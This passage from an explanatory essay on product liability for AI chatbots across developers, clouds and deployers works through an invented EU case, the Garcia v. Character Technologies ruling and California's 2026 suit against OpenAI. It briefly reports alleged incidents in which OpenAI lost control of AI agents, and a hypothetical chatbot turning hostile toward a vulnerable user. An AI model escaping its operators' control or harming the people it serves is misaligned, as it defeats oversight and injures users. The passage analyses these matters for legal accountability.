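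A compressed copy that refuses half as often could meet both, even though the compression falls far below the Commission's one-third threshold for models. A would argue that this is the threshold safety law sets. But it comes from non-binding guidelines on who must document and test a model, not on who pays for a hospital stay.

A may also be an importer, which here, unlike in the AI Act, means anyone who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If D is in California and A's Irish subsidiary is the first to supply the model in Europe, the subsidiary is liable for defects in D's weights even if A served them perfectly.

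Cloud B, which only resells access to D's servers, is probably a distributor. Nora can sue B only if she asks it to identify a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, and B fails to do so within a month. Denmark plans to keep a stricter national rule alongside this one. Under that rule, once a victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the distributor must prove that it didn't make the product dangerous.

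The Directive treats some online platforms like distributors if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was providing the product. This could apply to an app store that sells a chatbot to the public, but rarely to a cloud's catalogue, because its customers are businesses.

### D and the weights

D made the model, which is a component, so Nora can sue D directly if D's training left the model prone to become hostile to vulnerable people in long conversations. She might not have to sue in California, because she can also sue D's authorised representative in the EU. The representative D appointed under the AI Act probably qualifies as one.

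D isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of H's product, for example because H instructed the chatbot to be brutally honest with weak candidates. If A's compression caused the defect, D can argue that the model was sound when D delivered it, but only if the change was outside D's control. D can't log in to A's servers, but it delivers new versions through A, and the Directive counts the ability to supply updates "via a third party" as control. D could therefore also be liable for failing to send an update that was necessary for safety.

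D's best defence may be the date it began selling the model in Europe. If it has sold the model there since October 2026, the 1985 directive may still apply, along with the old dispute over whether software is a product. To avoid that directive, Nora would have to show either that a later update substantially modified the model, which counts as a new supply, or that A's copy was a separate product. H can't use this defence because it launched the chatbot in 2027.

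Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If the model on host C qualifies, Nora can't sue its developer, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A developer such as Moonshot, which publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model, would struggle to claim that it isn't acting commercially.

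### Proving where the fault lay

Nora can win against H without finding the faulty component. To win against A or D as a component maker, she must show that that company's component was defective and made the chatbot defective.

Once Nora has presented a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile it in a form she can understand. The court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order covers only evidence that the defendant has. H doesn't have A's server settings or D's test results, so Nora has good reason to sue all three together. Even then, A may have kept no record of the conversation. The court also presumes a defect if EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't do so. This presumption will help Nora against H once the high-risk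 rules apply, but those rules don't require A to keep logs.

Suppose A also changed its self-harm filter in June. Experts could replay Nora's side of the interview 200 times in each of several set-ups and count how often the chatbot turned on her. The results might look like this:

| Set-up | Harmful conversations out of 200 |
|---|---|
| D's own endpoint, H's instructions | 5 |
| A's uncompressed copy, H's instructions | 4 |
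| A's 4-bit copy, H's instructions | 40 |
| A's 4-bit copy, neutral instructions | 38 |
| A's 4-bit copy, H's instructions, A's filter from May | 2 |

In this invented case, D's weights and H's instructions made little difference. Compression raised the rate from 2% to 20%, so about nine in ten of the harmful conversations wouldn't have happened on the uncompressed copy. The May filter would have stopped almost all the harmful conversations. Both results suggest that A is responsible. If H had switched off the filter, the last row would count against H instead.

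A nine-in-ten chance may not satisfy every national court, since many normally require a high degree of probability. The Directive lowers the standard where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Nora then only has to show that the defect, or its link to her illness, is likely, and the defendant may try to disprove it. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require a claimant to explain how an AI system works.

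The replay is possible only if the June copy and both filters still exist. If A has replaced them, the answers H saved for its monthly comparison may be the best remaining evidence of what A served.

### Settling the bill

If a court awards Nora €60,000 and several companies are liable, she can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Neither a contract nor a legal cap can reduce what they owe her, so the developers' and clouds' disclaimers don't affect her. A company that pays her can then claim from the others under national law.

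Contracts may matter a great deal at that stage. Suppose H pays Nora, A's compression caused the injury, and A's terms limit its liability to the €12,000 that H paid it in the previous year. If national law upholds that limit, H must bear the remaining €48,000 for a change it couldn't see. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to claim from a small company whose software it uses, but has no matching rule to protect a small customer from a large supplier's liability limit.

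### Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The United States has no equivalent directive, and product liability there is mostly state law. Under the component-part rule, which many states follow, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A company that only sells a sound valve, for example, is not liable for a badly designed boiler.

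*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known attempt to apply the rule to AI. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let all but one of her claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

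According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the court reasoned that the alleged defects in the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. Google argued that the complaint didn't identify any Google part in the app or any substantial participation by Google in integrating one. The court disagreed, relying on allegations quoted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, including that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

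Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The ruling was narrower than that suggests. Google sold cloud services to Character Technologies, but it was also alleged to have developed the original model and worked on integrating it. A cloud that only rents out servers would have a much stronger defence. Cloud A falls in between, because it runs the model but didn't develop it.

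The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had done what Garcia alleged. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a cloud that hosts another company's model is a component maker.

If Nora lived in Florida, she could argue that A's compressed copy was itself a defective part. If the copy was sound and H's design caused the harm, her case against A would depend on how much A had helped H with the design. Her case would be stronger if a cloud engineer had spent a month setting up the interview chatbot with H than if A had only given H the documentation. The rule makes sense for a supplier that pushes a customer into a bad design, but it also discourages suppliers from helping a small company with safety.

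### California's case against OpenAI

California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the developer's own testing and does not address whether resellers are liable. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, but no cloud provider, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

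The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without their safeguards, in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

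The state sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which don't depend on the sale of a defective product. It is seeking court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000, but the court could count differently if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. A cloud could in principle face a similar claim if it advertised monitoring that it didn't carry out.

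Hugging Face couldn't claim compensation for an attack like this under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Companies can't claim under it, and a developer isn't liable for a model it never placed on the market or put into service.

### Control, visibility or joint liability

Under one theory, the company with the most control should pay, because it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a faulty compressed copy of a model would cost each of company A's 2,000 customers an average of €100 a year in claims, and a €50,000 test would catch the fault. No single customer would pay for the test, but company A would if it were liable for all the claims, which total €200,000 a year.

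The main objection is that control over a model service is divided. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while users know how they will use it but may never learn of its weaknesses. A company can also reduce its control on purpose. If liability depended on control alone, A would have a reason not to look at its traffic, and D would have a reason to publish the weights and leave the consequences to others.

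Under another theory, the company that the victim can find is liable. Nora saw H's name on the screen, and she shouldn't have to investigate a supply chain from a hospital bed. But H may be unable to pay, and it can't repair D's training or A's servers. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent could deter companies from using agents at all, unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They promote their own system for registering agents as the remedy, but their point about insurance doesn't depend on it.

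Joint liability gives the victim the best chance of being paid, but a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay everything because the others are bankrupt. Large suppliers could respond by raising prices or refusing to serve hiring tools, which would hurt small companies like H most. Still, someone has to bear the risk that H goes bankrupt. D or A can insure against it and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Nora can't do either, so joint liability towards victims seems the fairest of these rules.

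The companies still need a way to divide the cost of Nora's compensation among themselves. Reed and colleagues would keep the user of the AI primarily responsible, but also hold others in the chain responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Their paper, funded by the large cloud provider Microsoft, is about regulation rather than compensation, but its criteria would work well for the claims that H, A and D bring against each other after Nora is paid. Liability caps in standard contracts could prevent that division even when everyone agrees who was at fault.

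None of these theories helps the applicant who lost a job to a biased ranking, because the Directive doesn't cover her kind of loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including responsibility along the supply chain, with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so the stronger argument for a new law is the harm that existing law leaves out,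 such as when a hiring tool keeps hundreds of women from getting an interview but physically injures no one.
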